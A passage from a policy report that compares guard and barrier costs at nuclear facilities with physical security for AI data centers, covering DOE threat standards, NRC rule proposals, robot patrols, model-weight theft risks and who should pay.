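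A private operator negotiates its own prices and may pay less than a federal agency. Even at Paragon's prices, a basic unarmed post costs 24 to 30 percent as much as an NNSA post, and an armed post costs about half as much. But NNSA's figure also covers combat training, exercises and equipment, which a company that wanted a comparable force would have to pay for on top of the guards' hourly rates.

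Temporary cover costs extra. Paragon charges $50.19 an hour for a basic guard when a customer's request requires overtime, and $58.03 for emergency work, which can involve travel and lodging. If a data center opens before its fence sensors are working and needs four extra guards around the clock for six months, they would cost about $880,000 at the overtime rate. Having the sensors ready on time could save more than a small discount from the installer.

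### Ten posts at a large campus and at a small site

Some former officials, lawyers and people in the industry told Bloomberg Government that data centers might need security closer to that of nuclear plants. The NRC requires at least ten armed responders at a nuclear power plant, so the table uses ten posts to estimate what this would cost. It compares that cost with the construction costs of two hypothetical sites: a $20 billion campus for training AI models and a $50 million colocation site, which rents space to several companies.

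| Ten round-the-clock posts | Yearly cost | Share of the campus's construction cost | Share of the colocation site's construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unarmed guards | $3.7 million | 0.02 percent | 7 percent |
| Armed guards | $7.2 million | 0.04 percent | 14 percent |
| NNSA officers | $12.5 to $15.7 million | 0.06 to 0.08 percent | 25 to 31 percent |

The cost of guards is negligible compared with the cost of the campus. Staffing 27 armed posts for a year would cost about 0.1 percent of the construction cost. A very large campus may need more than ten posts to cover its grounds, but the guards' share of the total investment is even smaller once the chips are included.

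On a project of this size, a short delay can cost more than years of guarding. If the owner needs a 7 percent return, leaving $20 billion of buildings unused costs $3.8 million a day, slightly more than ten unarmed posts cost in a year. If a stronger barrier made all ten posts unnecessary for 15 years, the saving would be worth about $34 million today at a 7 percent discount rate, but the owner would lose all of it if the barrier delayed the opening by nine days. For a nuclear site, a late barrier mostly means paying its existing officers for longer. An AI developer in a hurry has a much stronger reason to hire guards now, or to design the barrier early enough that it causes no delay.

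At the small site, by contrast, ten unarmed posts over 15 years would cost about two-thirds as much as the building in today's money, and ten armed posts would cost more than the building. The owner is therefore likely to settle for one or two. If 20 tenants split the bill equally, each would pay about $18,500 a year for one unarmed post and about $185,000 for ten. A tenant with a valuable AI model might gladly pay for ten, but a tenant storing payroll records would not. The AI company would have to pay for the extra posts itself or move to a building where it is the only tenant.

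The equipment budgets differ just as much. If physical security gets 1 percent of the construction cost, the campus has $200 million for fences, locks and cameras. That amount would pay for ten unarmed posts for 54 years. The small site has $500,000, which would pay for one unarmed post for about 16 months.

Replacing guards with barriers also saves less money when the guards are cheap. At a 7 percent discount rate over 15 years, a barrier that saves one unarmed post is worth up to $3.4 million before upkeep, and one that saves an armed post is worth up to $6.5 million. An NNSA site could justify $10.7 million at the same rate, because its officers cost more and its barrier has 30 years to pay for itself. Commercial owners often want a higher return as well, and at 12 percent the value of replacing an unarmed post falls to $2.5 million.

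### Robot dogs and other ways to use fewer guards

Data center operators are nevertheless trying to use fewer guards. Dunton gives this as a main reason for adopting new security technology. The replacements for fixed posts that Dunton lists include cameras with automatic analysis, intercoms, robots and remote control centers. Operators also want to move guards to more useful work, so guard hours may fall by less than the number of posts.

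Better alarm software may save some of those hours. Dunton reports that users have seen up to 90 percent fewer nuisance alarms. At a site with 100 nuisance alarms a day, each taking a guard five minutes, that reduction would free about 2,700 hours a year, worth $116,000 at Paragon's basic price. But 90 percent is a best case from a trade association's paper, and the site saves money only if it can then schedule fewer guards.

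The most visible replacement for guards is Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, repeats the company's price of $175,000 to $300,000 and its estimate that a robot pays for itself within two years. The figures come from a Business Insider interview with Merry Frayne, a product director at Boston Dynamics, who also reported a "huge, huge uptick in interest" from data centers over the previous year. That interest may not have led to sales, and both the price and the payback estimate come from the seller.

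To pay for itself in two years, the robot has to save $87,500 to $150,000 a year. At Paragon's basic price, that means replacing about 6 to 10 hours of guard work a day. If upkeep costs 10 percent of the purchase price each year, as Middleton and colleagues assumed for security electronics, it has to replace about 7 to 12 hours. An operator paying $25 an hour for guards would need the most expensive robot to replace more than 16 hours a day, even before upkeep.

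The claim is plausible for a large site where guards spend much of the day on patrol. A $300,000 robot that replaced a round-the-clock post at $371,000 a year would pay for itself in less than ten months, so the company's estimate of two years implies a saving of less than half the cost of a post. Some of that saving may not come from guards, because customers also want the robots to inspect equipment, map sites and monitor construction. Spotting a leak early could easily be worth more to a data center than a few hours of patrol.

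As with the Nevada patrol robots, a person still has to decide how to respond to an alert and go to the scene. Someone also has to check visitors at the entrance. A data center operator could test the payback claim by comparing its billed guard hours for the years before and after a robot arrives, but Angelo gives no such comparison from a customer.

### More security jobs

Job advertisements suggest that data centers are spending more on security staff. *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing*, a 2026 Business Insider report, cites data from the job site Indeed showing that postings that mention both "physical security" and "data centers" have nearly quadrupled since early 2020. The number of guards at the average data center may have grown less than that, because companies have also built many more data centers and may advertise the same job several times if guards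 keep leaving.

Business Insider counted 1,240 data centers built or approved in the United States by the end of 2024. Staffing one round-the-clock post at each would take about 5,000 to 6,200 guards, more than twice the size of NNSA's protective force. Guard work at data centers could therefore become a large occupation even if each site has only a few posts.

Many of the new jobs involve planning or managing security rather than standing guard. The cloud company CoreWeave advertised $143,000 to $191,000 a year for someone to evaluate sites and set security standards. Amazon offered $24 to $42 an hour in Oregon for a specialist to manage security vendors and train workers, compared with the $18.28 a typical guard earns. Fluidstack, which provides computing for AI, advertised for a Senior Data Center Physical Security Engineer, whose duties range from hardening the perimeter to detecting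 tampering with a single rack of computers.

At Paragon's prices, replacing ten basic unarmed posts with ten armed ones adds about $3.5 million a year, enough to pay the base salaries of 18 to 24 specialists at CoreWeave's rates. Whether hiring specialists is a better use of the money depends on which attacks the operator is most worried about.

### What a guard post can and cannot stop

Guards are useful against threats that require someone to come to the building. They can turn away trespassers, notice damage or tampering, keep protesters outside and make it harder to steal equipment. Bloomberg Government reports that in a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats, from inside or outside, as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure.

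One clear reason to search people leaving a data center is to catch stolen hardware. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some of the AI chips Nvidia sells separately are small enough to smuggle, while a much larger chip from Cerebras would be harder to steal. A commercial guard who checks bags at the exit does the same job as a guard who checks for nuclear material at a fuel plant, but costs much less.

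Guards are less effective against people who have permission to be in the building, because a guard will let in a contractor with a valid badge. This is a particular problem at colocation sites, which make up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of its computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). Competitors from rival countries may rent space in the same building, and short-term contractors regularly service the equipment. Shah and Feldman warn that keycards, cameras and access logs offer only basic protection in this situation.

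Escorts would help, but if contractors make 20 three-hour visits a day, escorting them all takes 60 guard hours a day, equivalent to two and a half round-the-clock posts. At Paragon's basic price, that costs about $930,000 a year. The escorts would also need to understand the work well enough to recognize tampering, which is more than most contracts require of a basic guard. Locked enclosures and better screening of contractors may solve part of the problem more cheaply.

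Remote theft is even harder for guards to affect. An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are stored in computer files, and an intruder who gets into the network can copy them without coming near the building. No fence alarm goes off, so the guards have nothing to respond to. If the network is the weakest route to the weights, adding guards doesn't protect them any better until the operator secures the network.

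Recovery is also much less useful than it is at a nuclear site. Officers who catch a thief with stolen plutonium can bring all of it back, but a thief who has copied a model can copy it again in minutes. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the owner still has the original. The Foundation for American Innovation gives particular attention to checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model that developers save during training so they can restart after a fault. It recommends strong access controls on the systems that store them.

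Guards can still be useful to an AI developer. A capable state could try to enter the site if the network were well protected, so guards become more valuable as the operator's computer security improves. An operator with weak computer security should usually fix that first. After that, it can add ten unarmed guard posts at a large campus for a trivial share of its budget.

Guards also cannot stop air attacks. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three facilities in the Middle East belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Brookings reports that the company confirmed structural damage, interrupted power and water damage. Extra guards could not have prevented the strikes, though they could have helped with evacuation and kept people away from the damaged buildings.

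Protection from drones is expensive and uncertain. Brookings lists options including reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defense, but warns that they may not be reliable against sustained attacks by cheap drones. A private company also can't freely buy and operate an air defense system. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. Choosing a safer country may therefore protect a data center better than adding guards or walls.

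Operators can also spread the work over several sites, so that customers lose less if one stops. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centers partly for this reason. The argument for consolidating nuclear material is the opposite. An AI developer has reasons to do either, since a second copy of a model protects against losing it but gives a thief another place to steal it. Ten more unarmed posts at the second site would cost $3.7 million a year, which a large developer can easily afford, but securing another set of networks, staff and contractors would probably be harder.

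## Who decides how much protection is enough when it is expensive

A large AI developer can easily afford ten more guard posts, but there is no official requirement it can use to determine whether it needs them. DOE and the NRC decide how much protection nuclear sites need. Formally, the agency sets what a site must be able to withstand and the site then works out the cost, but in practice cost also affects the requirement. An agency can make protection cheaper by assuming weaker attackers, as DOE did in the 2000s, or by accepting a worse outcome from a successful attack, as the NRC proposed in 2026.

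### How DOE raised its design basis threat and then lowered it

DOE's requirement starts with the Postulated Threat, an intelligence estimate of what attackers might be able to do. The Defense Intelligence Agency prepared it with help from the FBI, the CIA and the Departments of Energy and Defense, according to POGO's *Transforming the U.S. Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009). DOE then used the estimate to write its own design basis threat, which determines what a site has to pay to defeat. Cost can therefore change the requirement even when the intelligence stays the same.

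The table gives the three versions that DOE issued between 2003 and 2005, with POGO's ranking of how demanding they were.

| Version | Deadline for sites | How demanding |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2006 | Least |
| October 2004 | October 2008 | Most |
| November 2005 | End of 2008 at most sites | In between |

GAO reported in July 2005 that DOE made the 2004 increase in response to GAO's own recommendations, criticism from Congress and a new review of intelligence. DOE gave the sites four years to comply because they needed time to prepare for a larger threat.

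The reasons for the reduction are harder to confirm. POGO writes that DOE concluded in November 2005 that the 2004 version would cost too much. Two months later, according to POGO, NNSA's administrator decided that even the 2005 version was unaffordable because of White House budget caps. POGO was campaigning for stronger protection and got much of its information from insiders, so its account of DOE's motives needs some support from other sources.

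GAO's report provides some of that support, but it came out four months before the revision, so it can't confirm the reason for it. DOE planned to meet the 2004 threat with an elite guard force, new technology, consolidation of material and better management. GAO found that this work was at an early stage, would need a lot of money, and might not be finished by the deadline. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, two DOE offices could not agree on how to divide the extra security costs of a plan to dilute the laboratory's uranium. Their dispute was delaying a measure that would have removed most of the security concern and could have lowered security costs.

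The 2005 revision is defensible on practical grounds. Sites will miss a requirement they cannot afford, and a lower one that they can meet may protect the material better. DOE also could not be sure the 2004 version was right, because intelligence about future attackers is uncertain.

Lowering the requirement hides the shortfall. If DOE had kept the 2004 version and admitted that some sites could not meet it, a named official would have had to accept the remaining risk, and Congress could have decided whether to pay to reduce it. Once DOE changed the requirement, a site could comply without being any better protected. The details were secret, so few people outside the department could judge whether DOE had changed it because of better intelligence or a smaller budget.

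Frequent changes also discouraged sites from acting promptly. DOE gave them four years to meet the 2004 version but replaced it after 13 months. It replaced the 2005 version in 2008, the year of that version's deadline. If a manager expects a one in three chance that DOE will withdraw a requirement within a year, waiting a year before starting a $10 million upgrade avoids an expected $3.3 million of wasted spending but leaves protection weaker in the meantime. A manager who has seen several revisions will be tempted to wait, or to add guards and postpone building barriers.

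The 2008 policy also allowed requirements to vary from site to site. POGO asked why sites guarding the same dangerous materials should meet different standards. One answer is that some sites would not hold the material for long. NNSA had already excused Livermore from the 2005 version because the laboratory was due to lose its high-security material by 2012. On cost alone, this made sense, because at a 3 percent discount rate a barrier that saves $864,000 a year is worth $16.9 million over 30 years but $3.2 million over four.

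However, material stolen from a laboratory that is about to give it up can do as much harm as material stolen from any other site. In 2007, the Senate Armed Services Committee insisted that every site with weapons-grade material be able to defend against the defined threat. A temporary exemption is easiest to justify if DOE spends the savings on moving the material sooner.

### The gap between DOE and NRC standards at fuel plants

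Different agencies can also regulate security for the same kind of material. In 2005, two private companies, Nuclear Fuel Services and BWXT, held DOE material at plants that made fuel for the Navy's reactors. The NRC regulated their security, under standards that the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) called much lower than DOE's. POGO estimated that matching DOE's standards would cost $180 million at each of the two sites, and it wanted DOE to take over the oversight.

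That estimate doesn't separate the cost of guards from the cost of construction. POGO's savings estimates for other sites covered three years. If this one does too, the cost was about $60 million a year per plant, some of it for one-time upgrades. POGO also measured the plants against DOE's 2004 threat, the most demanding version. DOE lowered its requirement later that year, so part of the gap probably closed without new spending at the plants.

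After September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered additional security at fuel plants with Category I material, but it limits what it expects licensees to defend against. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2024), written for a later reactor proposal, describes the design basis threat as an adversary that a licensee can "reasonably be expected to defend against". On this view, the government, not the company, is responsible for stopping a stronger adversary.

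This is a sensible limit on what a company should have to do by itself, but it is a weaker reason for giving the material less protection, because a stolen kilogram is equally dangerous whoever owned the building. If the threat exceeds what a private force can handle, the government can add its own protection or pay the company to provide more. At the naval fuel plants, the government was also the customer, so it would probably have paid for better security through the price of the fuel.

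Nobody outside the agencies can tell how large the gap is today, because both design basis threats are secret. The training rules are public, and in June 2026 the NRC proposed reducing the required drills and exercises at Category I plants from four a year to at most three. That would lower costs, but it does not show whether the plants' protection is moving closer to DOE's or further away.

### Alternative security rules for advanced reactors

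The NRC has also been considering whether some reactors need less protection because an attack on them would do less harm. In August 2024 it published *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors*, a proposed rule for small water-cooled reactors and reactors that use other coolants. Many of these designs would contain less radioactive material than a large plant and release it more slowly after a failure.

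The rule would be voluntary. A company would first have to show that radiation doses from an attack would stay below a set limit. It could then propose alternatives to the usual barriers, the minimum number of armed responders on site, or the second alarm station. It would still have to protect the plant against the design basis threat.

The NRC estimated what these requirements cost and what a plant might save. The yearly costs of the minimum force, the alarm station staff and the 15 jobs are the NRC's staffing estimates multiplied by the cost it assigns to each job.

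| Item | Cost or saving |
|---|---|
| One armed responder | $100,000 a year |
| Minimum response force, 50 employees | $5 million a year |
| Building a second alarm station on site | At least $1 million |
| Staffing that station, about five employees | $500,000 a year |
| Average saving per reactor from fewer responders, about 15 jobs | $1.5 million a year |
| Total saving at 11 reactors over 40 years | $203 million at 7 percent, $377 million at 3 percent |

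At $100,000 per responder and five responders per post, a round-the-clock post costs $500,000 a year. This is close to the $450,000 that Middleton and colleagues assumed, but less than half the cost of an NNSA post. The NRC expects further savings on training and weapons, so its figure probably leaves out much of the overhead in NNSA's budget.

The NRC's staffing numbers are also inconsistent. The agency assumes that a full-time employee works 1,510 hours a year. Keeping ten posts filled takes 87,600 hours a year, which would require 58 people, not 50, and cost $5.8 million. The average saving of 15 jobs is even less certain, because the range is 1 to 50. Relying on offsite responders may not save anything. In Sandia's study of a small reactor, the design with an offsite force needed more employees than the design with an onsite one.

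The savings on responders are between $18 million and $34 million per reactor, but the NRC left them out of the rule's net benefit, reasoning that a company could get the same savings under the existing rules by applying for an exemption. The NRC therefore counted only the savings from avoiding exemption requests, each of which costs the company about $41,000 and the NRC about $25,000. After subtracting the cost of writing the rule, the net benefit for all 11 reactors is about $80,000 at a 7 percent discount rate.

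The NRC discusses predictability but does not assign it a dollar value, so this accounting undervalues it. Suppose a design feature costs $12 million and would save $18.5 million in guard costs if the NRC approves a smaller force. If a clear rule allows the smaller force, the developer builds the feature. If approval depends on an exemption with a 50 percent chance of success, the expected saving is about $9 million, less than the feature costs, and the developer leaves it out. By the time the NRC decides, adding the feature may cost far more.

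Delays to the rule have removed much of that benefit. The NRC's commissioners approved work on it in 2018, and the cost analysis assumed a final rule in 2024 and 11 applications between 2024 and 2027. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), put the final rule in October 2027. If the applications arrive when the NRC expected, almost all will come before the rule.

### The broader proposal of June 2026

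In the meantime, developers can also use the licensing framework for advanced reactors that the NRC published in March 2026, which lets applicants choose results-based security rules. The June 2026 proposal would extend that choice to new plants licensed under the older frameworks. Its changes for existing plants include removing the fixed minimum of ten armed responders. A plant could rely entirely on police or other offsite responders, but only with the commissioners' prior approval.

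The proposal ties guard costs to design most closely in its treatment of target sets, the combinations of equipment that attackers would have to disable to cause a serious release. A company that chose this approach would analyze whether attackers within the design basis threat could disable any such combination and cause a release above the dose limit. If the plant could prevent that release without help from guards, alarms or operators, it would be exempt from most of the physical security rule, though it would still need measures such as cybersecurity and employee screening. If it needed guards or operators to prevent the release, it would have to keep the parts of the security program that support them.

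Avoiding the NRC's $5 million a year for a minimum response force is worth about $67 million over 40 years at a 7 percent discount rate, or $116 million at 3 percent. A developer could spend up to that much on thicker walls, passive cooling or a smaller core and still save money, provided that the analysis is sound.

Existing plants have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, the objective would instead be to prevent a release of radiation above a set dose. A plant could then accept some damage inside the reactor if the radiation outside stayed below the limit, so it might need fewer guards against the same assumed attackers.

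The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC's proposed rule would excuse security forces from preventing releases larger than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, also argues that local police have other priorities and lack the training and resources to replace a plant's own force. Any plant that still needed a physical protection program under the rule would have to be able to detect and defeat attackers, and existing plants could keep their present programs. McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, calls the proposal a responsible approach that does not limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

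The NRC expects the whole rule to save $45.2 million to $51.8 million a year, which suggests modest changes. That is an average of less than $1 million for each of the roughly 54 American nuclear power plants, or about the cost of two armed posts at the NRC's price. Some of the savings come from other changes, such as less frequent drug testing. Individual plants could still cut far more than the average, and those plants would worry critics most.

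Reducing training would save little by comparison. The proposal would cut the required tactical drills at power plants from four a year to two, and each officer would join a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. If each event takes eight hours, each officer would have about 21 more hours a year for other work. Based on the NRC's figures, that would save about $8,000 a year per post. A plant with ten posts would save about $80,000 a year, a small amount for the practice its officers would lose.

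Some requirements would become stricter. Several new reactors need uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, and large enough amounts of it fall into Category II, whose basic rules date from 1979. The NRC wants sites that hold such material to detect intruders promptly and delay the theft of large quantities. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed this part of the proposal. The stricter rules would probably raise costs for some of the developers who gain from the changes to the sabotage rules.

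Neither proposal was final by late October 2026. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026), last updated in September, lists January 12, 2027, as the planned date for the broader rule. At the end of October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order to reform the agency. If the broader rule takes effect as proposed, the 2024 version will add little. Until then, a developer who relies on either proposal is taking a risk with the design.

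### Security levels for AI developers

For a data center that does no classified work, the closest substitute for a design basis threat is a scale the research organization RAND published in 2024 for companies that want to protect their models' weights.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
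| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Like a design basis threat, the scale starts from the attacker, though most of it concerns computer security. But the developer picks the level, and no inspector stages an attack to check the result. A developer that finds SL4 too expensive can settle for SL3 without asking anyone, whereas DOE at least had to issue a new policy when it lowered its requirement.

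A standard for SL5 followed in 2026, with requirements for buildings as well as computers. NIST's draft SP 800-239 does not cover buildings. Neither document has the legal force of an NRC rule, but a customer could write either into a contract. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing certifications also leave gaps.

Timing matters most for the physical requirements, because walls are harder to change than software once the data center opens. The next table sorts the main physical choices by when an operator has to make them.

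| Feature | Latest convenient time to decide |
|---|---|
| Distance from roads and neighboring buildings | Choosing the site |
| Room for a second fence, search lanes and guard posts | Laying out the site |
| Strength of walls, floors and roof | Structural design |
| Shielding against signals from equipment | Before walls and cables are in place |
| Cameras, locks and badge readers | Fitting out, or later if there are spare cable channels |
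| Number of guards | Any time, allowing for recruitment and training |

Shielding is mainly a concern at SL4 and SL5, since capable states are the attackers most likely to collect stray signals from outside. A developer that expects to stay at SL3 could reasonably leave it out, but one that wants to move up later may find that its building is the obstacle. An operator that starts construction before NIST guidance covers buildings has to make the first four decisions without it.

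### Letting operators buy what their own losses justify

One view is that operators should decide, by comparing the cost of protection with what they would lose in a theft or an attack. They are likely to know better than a regulator what their models are worth. A model may also lose much of its commercial value within a year or two as competitors catch up, so a wall designed to last 40 years might outlast the value of what it protects by decades.

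The nuclear record partly supports this view. DOE issued four versions of its threat policy in six years, so official standards can change often. Detailed rules can also outlast their purpose. The NRC is only now proposing to drop a fixed lighting level for power plants, because modern sensors can detect people in much less light. A data center operator can change its cameras without waiting for a new regulation.

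Customers and insurers can provide some of the pressure that a regulator would. A customer renting computing power can demand a specific level of security, pay extra for it and inspect the result. This works well if the company paying for the protection also bears most of the loss, but less well for the theft of an AI model, which a hostile state or criminal group could use against other people.

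Suppose ten unarmed posts cost a total of $3.7 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a theft from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the posts prevent an average loss of $2 million a year, which is less than the developer would pay for them. If the theft would also cause $4 billion of harm to others, the posts prevent an average loss of $10 million a year, so they are worth buying for society as a whole. They are worth buying once the total harm exceeds $1.85 billion, but the developer has no financial reason to count other people's losses.

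The numbers are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. If most thefts happen over the network, ten guards may reduce the risk by much less than a fifth. The calculation still shows why an operator that acts sensibly for its shareholders can buy less protection than everyone else needs.

### Designing delay in before construction

Supporters of investing early in delay barriers accept that nobody knows which attackers will matter in ten years. They argue that this uncertainty is a reason to build the expensive, permanent parts now, because the alternative is to rebuild them later or pay for guards indefinitely.

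At a data center, the argument for building protection early depends heavily on lost operating time. At a 7 percent return, idle buildings on a $20 billion campus cost about $3.8 million a day. Suppose that extra walls and shielding would cost $50 million during construction. Adding them five years later would cost $150 million and close the site for 30 days, for a total of about $265 million, or $189 million in today's money. Building them now is worthwhile if the chance of needing them is above about 26 percent. If the later work didn't require closing the site, the threshold would rise to 47 percent.

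Including the chips would raise the cost of lost time, so the real threshold could be lower. But if a $50 million feature such as a barrier delayed the opening by two weeks, the delay would cost more than the feature itself. Early investment is easiest to justify for features that fit into the normal construction schedule, such as a better site layout, and hardest for unfamiliar ones that need new suppliers or approvals.

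Whitehead and colleagues suggest leaving room for later upgrades to nuclear buildings. This is a sensible compromise for fences and guard posts, but it is less useful for shielding or thick walls, because most of the cost of adding those later comes from working inside an occupied building.

The main weakness of this position is that designers need to know what they are designing against, because the right thickness for a wall depends on the attacker. Nuclear designers have an official description of the threat, even if it changes, but data center designers have to guess. They might spend $50 million on the wrong feature while intruders copy the model through the network.

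### A government threat and a shared bill

The third position is that government should decide which attackers a frontier data center must stop, and should pay part of the cost. Government has better intelligence about foreign states than a company does. It also represents the people who would suffer from a theft but have no contract with the developer.

The reasoning behind the NRC's limit on what a private licensee has to defeat also supports splitting the cost of protection between the developer and the government. It is fair to expect a developer to keep out thieves and ordinary criminals. Defending a building against a top-priority operation by a major state is closer to national defense, which companies do not normally pay for directly. In the example above, the developer would be willing to spend $2 million a year, so the government would need to add at least $1.7 million to fund the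 ten posts.

The government could also require the posts without paying for them. A $20 billion campus does not need a subsidy to cover $3.7 million a year, and taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for a very rich company's guards. At the $50 million colocation site, the same posts would cost about 7 percent of the building's price every year. The choice there would be to use public money or to move the most valuable models elsewhere, which is probably cheaper. Public money is easier to justify for the unusual costs of SL5, such as sharing secret intelligence or testing a site against the methods a state would use.

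Cost would still influence the requirement under government control. DOE both defined the threat its sites had to defend against and paid for the defenses, and according to POGO, it lowered that threat when its budget ran short. The NRC sets requirements that companies pay for, and its 2026 proposal follows a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on those companies. An agency that paid half of a data center's security bill would have its own reason to prefer a requirement based on a weaker threat.

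One safeguard would be to keep the intelligence estimate separate from the requirement, as DOE's system did, and to report any gap between them to Congress. The details could stay secret, but legislators would still learn that an agency had left some attackers out of the requirement because of the cost. They could then provide more money or accept the risk openly.

### AI data centers on DOE land

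The question of who pays may first arise in practice on DOE's own land. In July 2025 the department chose four sites where private companies would build AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River already have large security operations, so a developer there might gain some protection from taxpayer-funded patrols and gates. That would not make its building part of a protected area, and the developer would still need its own access controls.

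Who pays for any additional guards depends on the terms of each lease. DOE has a precedent for charging, since outside customers already pay part of the security costs at NNSA's laboratories and plants. But the price could be disputed, because one more round-the-clock post from the site's armed force would add about $864,000 a year in pay and benefits at NNSA's estimated rates, while its full average cost is $1.25 million to $1.6 million.

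Charging only the added cost is fair for a single post if the site has spare capacity. If many data center buildings follow, the site may have to expand its training and supervision, and taxpayers would then be subsidizing the developer. The risk is greatest at a site with a fixed budget. Idaho's security budget stays at $160 million a year through 2027, so ten unreimbursed posts would use more than 5 percent of it and take officers away from the laboratory's own work.

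A lease that charges the full average cost would avoid the subsidy. It would also encourage the developer to hire its own unarmed guards, at about $371,000 a post, even if the government thinks the model inside needs an armed response. DOE would then have to specify both the price and the level of protection in the lease.
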